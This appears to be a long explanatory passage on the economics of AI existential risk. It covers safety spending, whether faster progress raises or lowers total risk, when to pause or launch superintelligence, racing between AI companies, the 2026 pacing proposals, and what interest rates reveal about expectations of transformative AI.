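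One way around the problem is to ask how much spending would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. The lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $10 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 3 in a million, for example from 1% to 0.9997%.

Jones's baseline assumes that $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in a million, so it fails the check. But he set that figure by considering what spending a whole year's GDP, $31 trillion, would achieve. The first $10 billion could pay for the most promising research and would probably reduce the risk far more than the last $10 billion. Donors and governments may therefore be spending much too little now, even if 16% of GDP would be excessive.

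A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the value Jones places on one. At that price, $10 billion could save two million lives. To save as many of the world's eight billion people in expectation, the same money would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, more than 80 times the American threshold. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was following the US government's normal practice of counting American lives at American values. This is a good answer for a government agency setting a safety budget, but not for a donor who could give to either cause.

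### Could anyone spend that much well?

Even donors with money to give are short of people to direct it. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the foundation, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give away tens of billions of dollars but depend on very few advisers to find projects. It suggests that a new grantmaker there could plausibly direct more than $100 million in the first year. At $100 million each, giving away $310 billion would take 3,100 grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI teams.

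A government that tried to spend that much next year would probably waste most of it. Laboratories might relabel ordinary product work as safety research, and some of the results might help make AI more powerful. But money can expand a field over several years, and Coefficient Giving argues that funding is worth more now than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

Society can also reduce the risk by giving up economic output, which doesn't require grants. Most of the 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 comparison was lost output, not spending on vaccines or masks. Jones suggests slowing AI development or concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research. Either could cost hundreds of billions of dollars in lost output without requiring thousands of new grantmakers.

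### Who should pay?

If the United States paid to prevent extinction, the other 96% of humanity would benefit without paying. Jones's calculation partly avoids this free-rider problem by counting only American lives, so any spending it justifies would be worth it for Americans even if nobody else contributed.

Smaller countries have much less reason to pay. A country of five million people that valued each life as highly as the US does would find spending $10 billion worthwhile only if that cut the risk by about 200 in a million, nearly 70 times the American threshold. If every country considered only its own citizens, the world would therefore spend too little. Safety work in one country also gives little protection against an AI built in another, unless that AI's developers use the results. Publishing the research would make that more likely but wouldn't guarantee it.

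Because AI companies bear little of the risk they create, Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, and using the revenue for safety research. Goldman Sachs expects $581 billion of AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. If half of that went to chips and a 10% tax didn't reduce sales, the tax would raise about $29 billion a year, roughly 16 times what donors expect to give.

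## Does faster technological progress raise or lower total risk?

Society can also try to reduce the risk from new technology by developing it more slowly. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that this is often a mistake, because the world is already dangerous and slow progress keeps people in danger for longer.

Whether faster technological progress raises or lowers total risk depends on the kind of danger. *State risk* builds up with the time people spend at a given level of technology. As long as nuclear arsenals exist, for example, every year brings another chance of nuclear war. *Transition risk* comes with each advance, however long the advance takes. Switching on the first superintelligence would be a transition risk if it either killed everyone at once or turned out to be safe.

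### How the models developed

In his 2016 paper *Life and Growth*, Charles Jones compared invention to Russian roulette, with every new idea carrying a small chance of disaster. If γ is above 1, a social planner eventually stops invention, for the same reason as in his later model of AI.

Jones also let inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Aschenbrenner did the same in *Existential risk and growth* (2020). He suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In that case, faster growth would raise the danger at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run. He acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and research rapidly got harder.

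In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced this with a simpler model, which they revised in December 2025 and January 2026. In this model, technology advances at a given speed, and the planner decides only how cautiously to use it.

### Why going faster can be safer

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Call it *h*(*A*). Getting through a small step *dA* takes *dA* divided by the speed of progress, so adding up the danger over all the steps gives

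accumulated hazard = ∫ [*h*(*A*) / speed at *A*] *dA*.

Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time spent at every level, which halves the accumulated hazard. In the example below, humanity must pass through three dangerous stages before it reaches safety.

| Stage | Hazard rate | Hazard accumulated at normal speed (50 years per stage) | Hazard accumulated at double speed (25 years per stage) |
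|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% a year | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.5% a year | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.2% a year | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of catastrophe | | 33% | 18% |

The faster version might not seem safer to people living through it. They would reach the most dangerous stage after 25 years instead of 50, so their risk over the first 50 years would be 14% rather than 5%. Someone who cares only about the next few decades therefore has a better reason to slow down than someone who cares about the distant future, which is the reverse of the usual argument.

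Stopping at stage 1 would make an eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if history kept repeating, one of them would presumably end in disaster. That could take a long time, though, and in the example a world that stopped at stage 1 would accumulate less hazard than the double-speed world for 200 years.

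The argument also requires the hazard to fall far enough eventually. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any steady speed, and going faster may only bring it sooner. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's 2019 announcement of an early draft, Benjamin Todd asked whether the expected number of lives matters more than the chance of lasting forever. Aschenbrenner replied that futures in which humanity survives for a very long time are so valuable that they dominate the calculation. Someone who would be content with humanity surviving another 10,000 years could disagree.

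### What if the danger comes from the advances themselves?

Suppose humanity will carry out six experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is about 6% whether they take six years or sixty. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster doesn't change what is in the urn. Stopping after three experiments would lower the risk, but delaying all six would lower it only if people used the extra time to make the experiments safer.

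Speed can also affect how dangerous each advance is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly transition hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, speed doesn't change the total hazard. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous for half as many years, so the total hazard doubles. That could happen if developers had less time to test each system before building the next.

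When both kinds of risk are present, there can be a safest speed. Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years at normal speed, which we call *s* = 1. Let *a* be the yearly state risk and *b* the yearly transition risk at normal speed. With ζ = 2,

accumulated hazard = 100 × (*a*/*s* + *b* × *s*),

which is lowest when *s* = √(*a*/*b*). The table shows the chance of catastrophe for two sets of numbers that give the same risk at normal speed.

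| Speed | Mostly state risk (*a* = 0.2%, *b* = 0.05%) | Mostly transition risk (*a* = 0.05%, *b* = 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 35% | 18% |
| Normal | 22% | 22% |
| Double | 18% | 35% |
| Four times | 22% | 56% |

In their 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the safest speed may be finite but point out that it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. Their abstract adds that this speed "may easily be high". A positive safest speed rules out only a complete stop as the safest choice. In the table, the safest speed is twice the normal speed in one column and half of it in the other.

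In a 2020 comment on the announcement, Trammell guessed that most of the present danger is state risk. He suggested that if the hazard is 1% a century, halting growth might lower it only to 0.8%, because the nuclear stockpiles and the unstable climate would remain. The first column has the same four-to-one split.

Another commenter expected a halt to help far more. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a risk of about 19% from human activity over the next century. The commenter calculated that this would fall to between 0.3% and 4% if AI and unforeseen technologies were left out and the figure for engineered pandemics were lowered. Trammell replied that most of the 19% comes from developments Ord expects later this century, so it doesn't measure the risk we face today. This is a fair correction, but it also means that, by Ord's figures, today's mix of risks is a poor guide to the mix we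 will face once powerful AI arrives.

### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard might eventually fall. In the *existential risk Kuznets curve*, technology makes the world more dangerous until people are rich enough to give up a lot of consumption for safety, and then the hazard falls. The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops, and later economists described a similar curve for pollution.

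In the model, *A* is the most that people could consume, and they actually consume a share *x* of it. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky product or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

*h* = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β.

Here *k* sets the overall level of danger, α is how fast danger rises with technology, and β is how strongly it falls when people give up consumption. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people spend all the gains on safety, keeping their old standard of living, *x* halves and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. Spending the gains this way reduces the hazard only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, people could stay safe only by getting poorer and poorer.

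At first people are too poor for safety to be worth paying for, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Once safety becomes worth paying for, *x* falls. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually changes each year by

−*g* × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where *g* is the growth rate of technology. With γ = 1.5 and 2% growth, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year. People give up a growing share of what they could consume, but their consumption still rises by 0.8% a year.

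Given that β is greater than α, humanity therefore has a chance of surviving indefinitely if and only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow because the same amount of hazard accumulates over every tenfold increase in time, such as from year 100 to year 1,000 and from year 1,000 to year 10,000. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

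Growth also has to stay fast enough. If technology improved by the same absolute amount every year, instead of by the same percentage, the planner would increase safety spending too slowly and catastrophe would be certain.

In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the risk to humanity's survival is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's long-run chance of survival is 65%. Jumping ahead ten years in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Halving the yearly risk for the next 18 years would raise it by the same amount, so even in this model, modest safety measures can help as much as a large acceleration.

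In the simulation, more than 90% of the remaining danger comes after the hazard peaks, because the hazard falls so slowly afterwards.

### Does the argument apply to AI?

The model suits dangers that last as long as the technology does. Growiec and Prettner's hazard that rises with consumption is one such danger, but a takeover by the first superintelligence would be closer to a transition risk. In their slides for a 2025 conference talk, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk.

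They find that good policy can make acceleration safer even then. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a short burst of faster progress lowers transition risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5, whereas speed is already dangerous at ζ = 2 if policy doesn't change. The higher limit depends on a drastic response from the planner. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed of progress would cut the danger at each stage by about a third, but only because the planner would cut everyone's consumption by 43% for as long as the burst lasted. That is about ten times what Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, and no government is likely to impose it just because AI is advancing quickly.

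The calculation also assumes that one sacrifice makes every experiment safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the model exaggerates this effect. Testing wastewater for new viruses protects people from all the laboratories in a city, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Companies would similarly have to test each new AI model separately, though they could share what they learn about testing.

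The time scale is another problem. One reader of Aschenbrenner's draft noted that its graphs covered hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100, when faster growth increases the danger. Another replied that different parameters would make the curve span less time, but conceded that the long-term benefits would never arrive if AI determined humanity's fate first. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, also questions whether the argument still works if AI makes the peak in risk very high. It still works if the danger is purely state risk, because crossing a higher peak faster avoids even more risk. But a high peak also makes it more attractive to wait at a lower level while people look for a safer way across.

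### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration of all technology together. Speeding up dangerous technology while protection improves no faster than before can instead raise total risk, and they give an example in which it reduces the chance of survival to zero.

A less extreme example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose the world faces a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes until it builds a superintelligence, which either kills everyone or ends all the other dangers. A superintelligence built today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, but each decade of safety research at the present pace halves that chance.

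| When the superintelligence arrives | Risk while waiting | Risk from the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 20 years | 2% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| In 10 years, with safety research at its present pace | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| In 10 years, with safety research twice as fast | 1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Faster progress lowers total risk only if safety research speeds up too. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft cited two reasons it might not. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and that people put less effort into it. Yudkowsky argues that adding researchers and computers helps people build unsafe AI more than safe AI. But researchers may need advanced systems to study their faults, and AI could do some of the safety work. If so, delaying AI would also delay some safety research.

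### Who is the planner?

Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner's early version was "assuming away approximately all of the problem", according to a reader who quoted him under the 2019 announcement. The early version treated the world as one decision-maker weighing consumption against danger. Such a decision-maker would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, and would have prepared for Covid-19 after earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Real countries build dangerous weapons because they fear one another, and they free-ride on one another's safety measures.

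If Shulman is right, whether the world is united matters more than how rich it is. A united world could already be both rich and safe, while rival powers might go on taking risks however rich they became. The United States had its largest nuclear arsenal in the 1960s, when it was richer than ever before. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also concludes that the danger from an AI race depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology.

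The later model still assumes that policy is optimal, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little to reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think slowing progress can reduce total state risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of getting richer sooner.

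They also warn against reading their work as a case for leaving AI unregulated, since faster growth makes people safer in the model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They note that the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* could be read as an argument that society should never give up much consumption for safety, a view that nothing in their paper supports.

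## When should AI development be slowed, and what does competition change?

Slowing AI down is worthwhile if people use the extra time to find out how dangerous it is or to make it safer. But delay also postpones the benefits, some people die before they can receive them, and a rival may catch up. A single social planner could weigh all of this, but companies in a race often can't, and they may go faster than any of them would like.

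### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but may do serious, irreversible harm. Society doesn't know at first whether it will, but gradually finds out. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

Suppose AI would bring benefits worth 1 a year for the next 20 years if it is safe, but there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it would bring no benefits and do permanent damage worth 40. Suppose also that two years of research, or a two-year trial, would reveal whether it is dangerous.

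| What society does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopts AI everywhere now | 8 |
| Waits two years, then adopts it if it is safe | 14.4 |
| Tries it in a tenth of the economy for two years, then adopts it everywhere if it is safe | 13.8 |
| Runs the same trial, but a dangerous AI does its full damage even there | 6.6 |

A planner who had to choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it would adopt it now, because that is worth 8 and never adopting is worth nothing. Waiting is better still, because it gives up benefits worth 1.6 on average but avoids an expected loss of 8. If people could undo the damage at a cost of only 2, adopting AI immediately would be best.

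Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

Joshua Gans objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that people may learn about harms mainly by using AI. If so, waiting teaches them little, and faster adoption can be safer because it reveals problems sooner. This is a good argument about harms such as those from biased hiring software, where a limited trial does limited damage. It is much weaker for extinction, because a trial that can do all the damage itself is worse than no trial, as the last row of the table shows.

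In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting with learning by doing. Their regulator caps how much a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that such a speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows. In their model, the company is at least as keen on the technology as society is, so society would share any reason the company has for going slower than the limit. However, the model has only one company, so no competitor can overtake it.

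### Weighing delay against deaths

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, their expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

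The 97% figure assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

People could also wait for AI to become safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the chance after a successful one (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

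(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the gain and loss from waiting another year balance at a risk of about 19%. At a risk of 20%, for example, another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But each person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. They would miss out on a longer life only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so this lowers their chance of a longer life by about 2 points too. The table gives Bostrom's results for several starting risks.

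| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9 years | wait 14 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

With slow enough safety progress, the model recommends an immediate launch even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

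In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's focus on people alive today, which he finds uncharacteristic because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the future. A planner who cared only about whether humanity survives would wait much longer to launch. Suppose the world faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes until the launch, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. By the same formula, the planner should launch when the AI risk reaches about 0.9%, after 29 years instead of eight months.

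In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent from deploying AGI, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Safety techniques could then increase the danger by making a risky launch just safe enough for a selfish person to attempt.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people now alive also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that they want their parents to live too, which is a reason to hurry. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he doesn't think is the whole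 truth. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means nobody should base policy on the 97%. Another reader pointed out that the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

Based on his more detailed models, Bostrom recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AI quickly and then pausing before releasing it, often for a few months to a few years. He argues that researchers would learn most about safety once they had the finished system to study. He also warns that a badly planned pause could come too early and discredit later calls for a pause, move the work to less scrupulous developers, or turn into a permanent ban.

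### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

Whether to delay AI development depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that doesn't know this rate. The regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe and limit how far development falls behind schedule, so that a rival can't take the lead. Gan shows that it can guarantee both limits only if safety research is productive enough.

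Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. These inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan allows a delay of up to 12 months, the group's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

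The cap is a combined hazard of about 4.9% a month for three companies. Without any protection, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Even if the companies used all their computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total, which is within the 30 months they have. If research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, and no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline. Meeting both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity.

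Gan also describes a policy that works at 69% of the assumed productivity. For the first year, companies stop making AI more capable and use all their computing power for safety research, while the amount they own quadruples. They can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

At 69% productivity, this policy lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. But they would receive nothing for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version would also lower the risk to 8%, and customers would lose 4.1% of the value of their services.

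The assumed productivity of safety research is uncertain. The AI Futures Project judged that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40%. Gan treated this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it.

The policy also assumes that lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones. If half the knowledge became useless along the way, learning first would require research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Such a loss is a real possibility, since MIRI's researchers expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced AI. It would also favour Bostrom's late pause, but only slightly in Gan's scenario. If half the knowledge is lost and research productivity triples as AI improves, the best time for a year's pause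 is after about nine months, which lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could do harm, because it would prolong the *state risk* from systems already in use. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. In Gan's scenario where safety research is useless, this proposal raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

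A monthly cap on the hazard can also allow a high total risk. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The learn-first policy has a much lower total risk because its hazard is far below the cap most of the time.

### Cutting safety to win

The models discussed so far assume that companies do what the planner or regulator wants. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped this assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

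In a simple example of how this goes wrong, two equally skilled companies each choose to be careful or hasty. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if a careful company wins and 20% if a hasty one does. When both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty company beats a careful one 80% of the time. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 100, and any other result is worth nothing. The table shows a company's expected payoff.

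| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| Company is hasty | 64 | 40 |

Each company does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does, so both are hasty. Each then expects 40 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both were careful, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% instead of 5%. Competition causes this haste. A company without a rival would be careful, because care would be worth 95 to it and haste only 80.

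The result also depends on how much the companies mind losing. If the loser valued a safe victory by its rival at 90, perhaps because the winner had promised to share the gains, each company would do better by being careful.

Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. They also find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

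Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. This can be rational because a company that drops out is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. Mergers could therefore make AI safer in some circumstances, as could limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer. But having fewer companies would also concentrate power, which is a danger in the gradual scenarios.

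### When can rivals hold back?

In the two-company example, a higher risk can lead to more caution. If haste carried a risk above 41%, a company would prefer to be careful as long as its rival was. It would be careful against a hasty rival only if the risk were above 62%. Between 41% and 62%, both companies might be careful or both might be hasty, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a catastrophe becomes possible once the more advanced AI gets ahead of that research. The companies can race, or they can *pace*, advancing only as fast as safety research. When the hazard is low, they race. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable. When it is high, only pacing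 is stable.

Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed. Suppose a company's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. The two boundaries are then hazard rates of

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research lowers the danger and also makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less speed to stay safe.

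Companies respond to the risk they perceive, so if their leaders share the superforecasters' low estimates, they may race even when the real danger is high enough to make pacing rational. In this model, companies also lose only their profits in a catastrophe, so they would race at risks that the public would find unacceptable.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide a new system until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At an intermediate hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay before the rival reacts is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose their precautions only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if one company breaks away, its rival can punish it by racing too. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help if companies can keep watching each other and respond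 in time.

Gan (2026) uses the same scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to estimate the effect of competition. In this version, the 18 months and the 75% risk result from three companies racing. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interests, the companies would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%.

Part of the gap arises because each company bears only a third of the danger it adds, but most of it comes from the contest to be first. This conclusion is less firm than it looks because Gan assumed how strongly companies respond to the contest rather than measuring it, choosing a value that would make them put half their computing power into research.

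A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule that applied to every company, because its rivals would slow down only partly. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down. But companies would keep some research secret, and publication would also help foreign rivals and terrorists.

### The 2026 proposals

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down and give safety research time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of leading companies. A common rule could do that, since it would limit competition among companies that jointly benefit from the limit.

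Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Even if all three companies in the model put a quarter of their computing power into safety without slowing down, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

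In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law that would let the government block risky training and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The law would apply to every leading American developer, so it would be closer to Gan's common rule than a voluntary promise is, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad.

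Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay. Even at the productivity Gan assumes, three more days of safety research would remove less than 1% of the later hazard. The delay could still be worthwhile if it stops someone from stealing the model or reveals a fault before training starts.

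## Do interest rates and asset prices reflect the risk?

Some economists have looked for signs of the risk in market prices, especially long-term interest rates, because investors lose money when they misjudge the future, while people who publish a p(doom) lose little if they are wrong.

### How a chance of extinction raises interest rates

Saving means giving up something now in order to have more later. People ask for interest because they are impatient, because they may not live to spend the money, and because they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. If ρ is impatience, δ the yearly hazard of extinction and *g* the expected growth of consumption, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

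*r* ≈ ρ + δ + γ*g*.

Here γ is risk aversion, as in Jones's models. To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone lends one unit of consumption for a year. They get back 1 + *r* units, but only with probability 1 − δ. Impatience and greater wealth reduce what each unit is worth to them by about ρ and γ*g*. They break even when

(1 − ρ)(1 − δ)(1 − γ*g*)(1 + *r*) = 1,

which gives the formula above when all the numbers are small.

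With impatience of 1%, growth of 1% and γ = 1, the interest rate is 2%. A 1% annual hazard of extinction raises it to 3%, which cuts the price of a promise to pay $100 in 30 years from $55 to $41. Buyers pay 26% less because there is a 26% chance that humanity goes extinct before the payment is due, which would make the promise worthless to them.

| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
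| 1% growth and no danger | 2% |
| 1% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction | 3% |
| 2% growth and no danger | 3% |
| 30% growth and no danger | 31% |
| 1% growth and a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that halves everyone's consumption | 1% |

The second and third rows give the same rate, so nobody can tell from the rate alone whether investors fear extinction or expect faster growth.

If borrowers can still repay, the catastrophe in the last row lowers the interest rate instead, because survivors who have lost half their consumption would badly need their savings. An investor who thought extinction and this lesser catastrophe were each 1% likely would accept an interest rate of 2%, the same as an investor who feared neither. Greater uncertainty about growth also lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution.

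### Do investors expect transformative AI?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates would be very high if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction soon. When they first made this argument, in an online post, they noted that the American 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at only 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

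To test whether expected growth raises real rates, they compared professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years with the yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. They also estimated real rates for a larger group of countries by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1. At that average, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 14 points to the real rate. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

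By March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mostly to central banks' fight against inflation. He thinks rates are still strong evidence against 30% growth in the near future, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them.

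Company spending suggests more optimism. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investments in 2025, and that forecasters expect roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending is weak evidence about extinction risk, though, because a company that saw a 10% chance of extinction would still want to be ready for the 90% chance that humanity survives.

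New products could also weaken the link between growth and interest rates. If AI creates products well worth buying, extra money might matter just as much to people after they get rich, and rapid growth would not raise rates. A reply to *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that this weakens the inference from interest rates, but still treats low rates as evidence that most investors don't expect such AI soon. The objection doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be alive to use the new products.

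### Do people who expect to die save less?

Chow and colleagues rely on studies of how people respond to the prospect of their own death, because they have no estimate of how much extinction risk raises interest rates. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In an experiment there, people invested more in farming and livestock once researchers had corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Americans who expect to die early save less, even after researchers account for differences in income and attitudes to risk.

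Someone who expects to die early may still save for their children, but extinction would leave no heirs. Fear of extinction could therefore reduce saving more than fear of an early death does.

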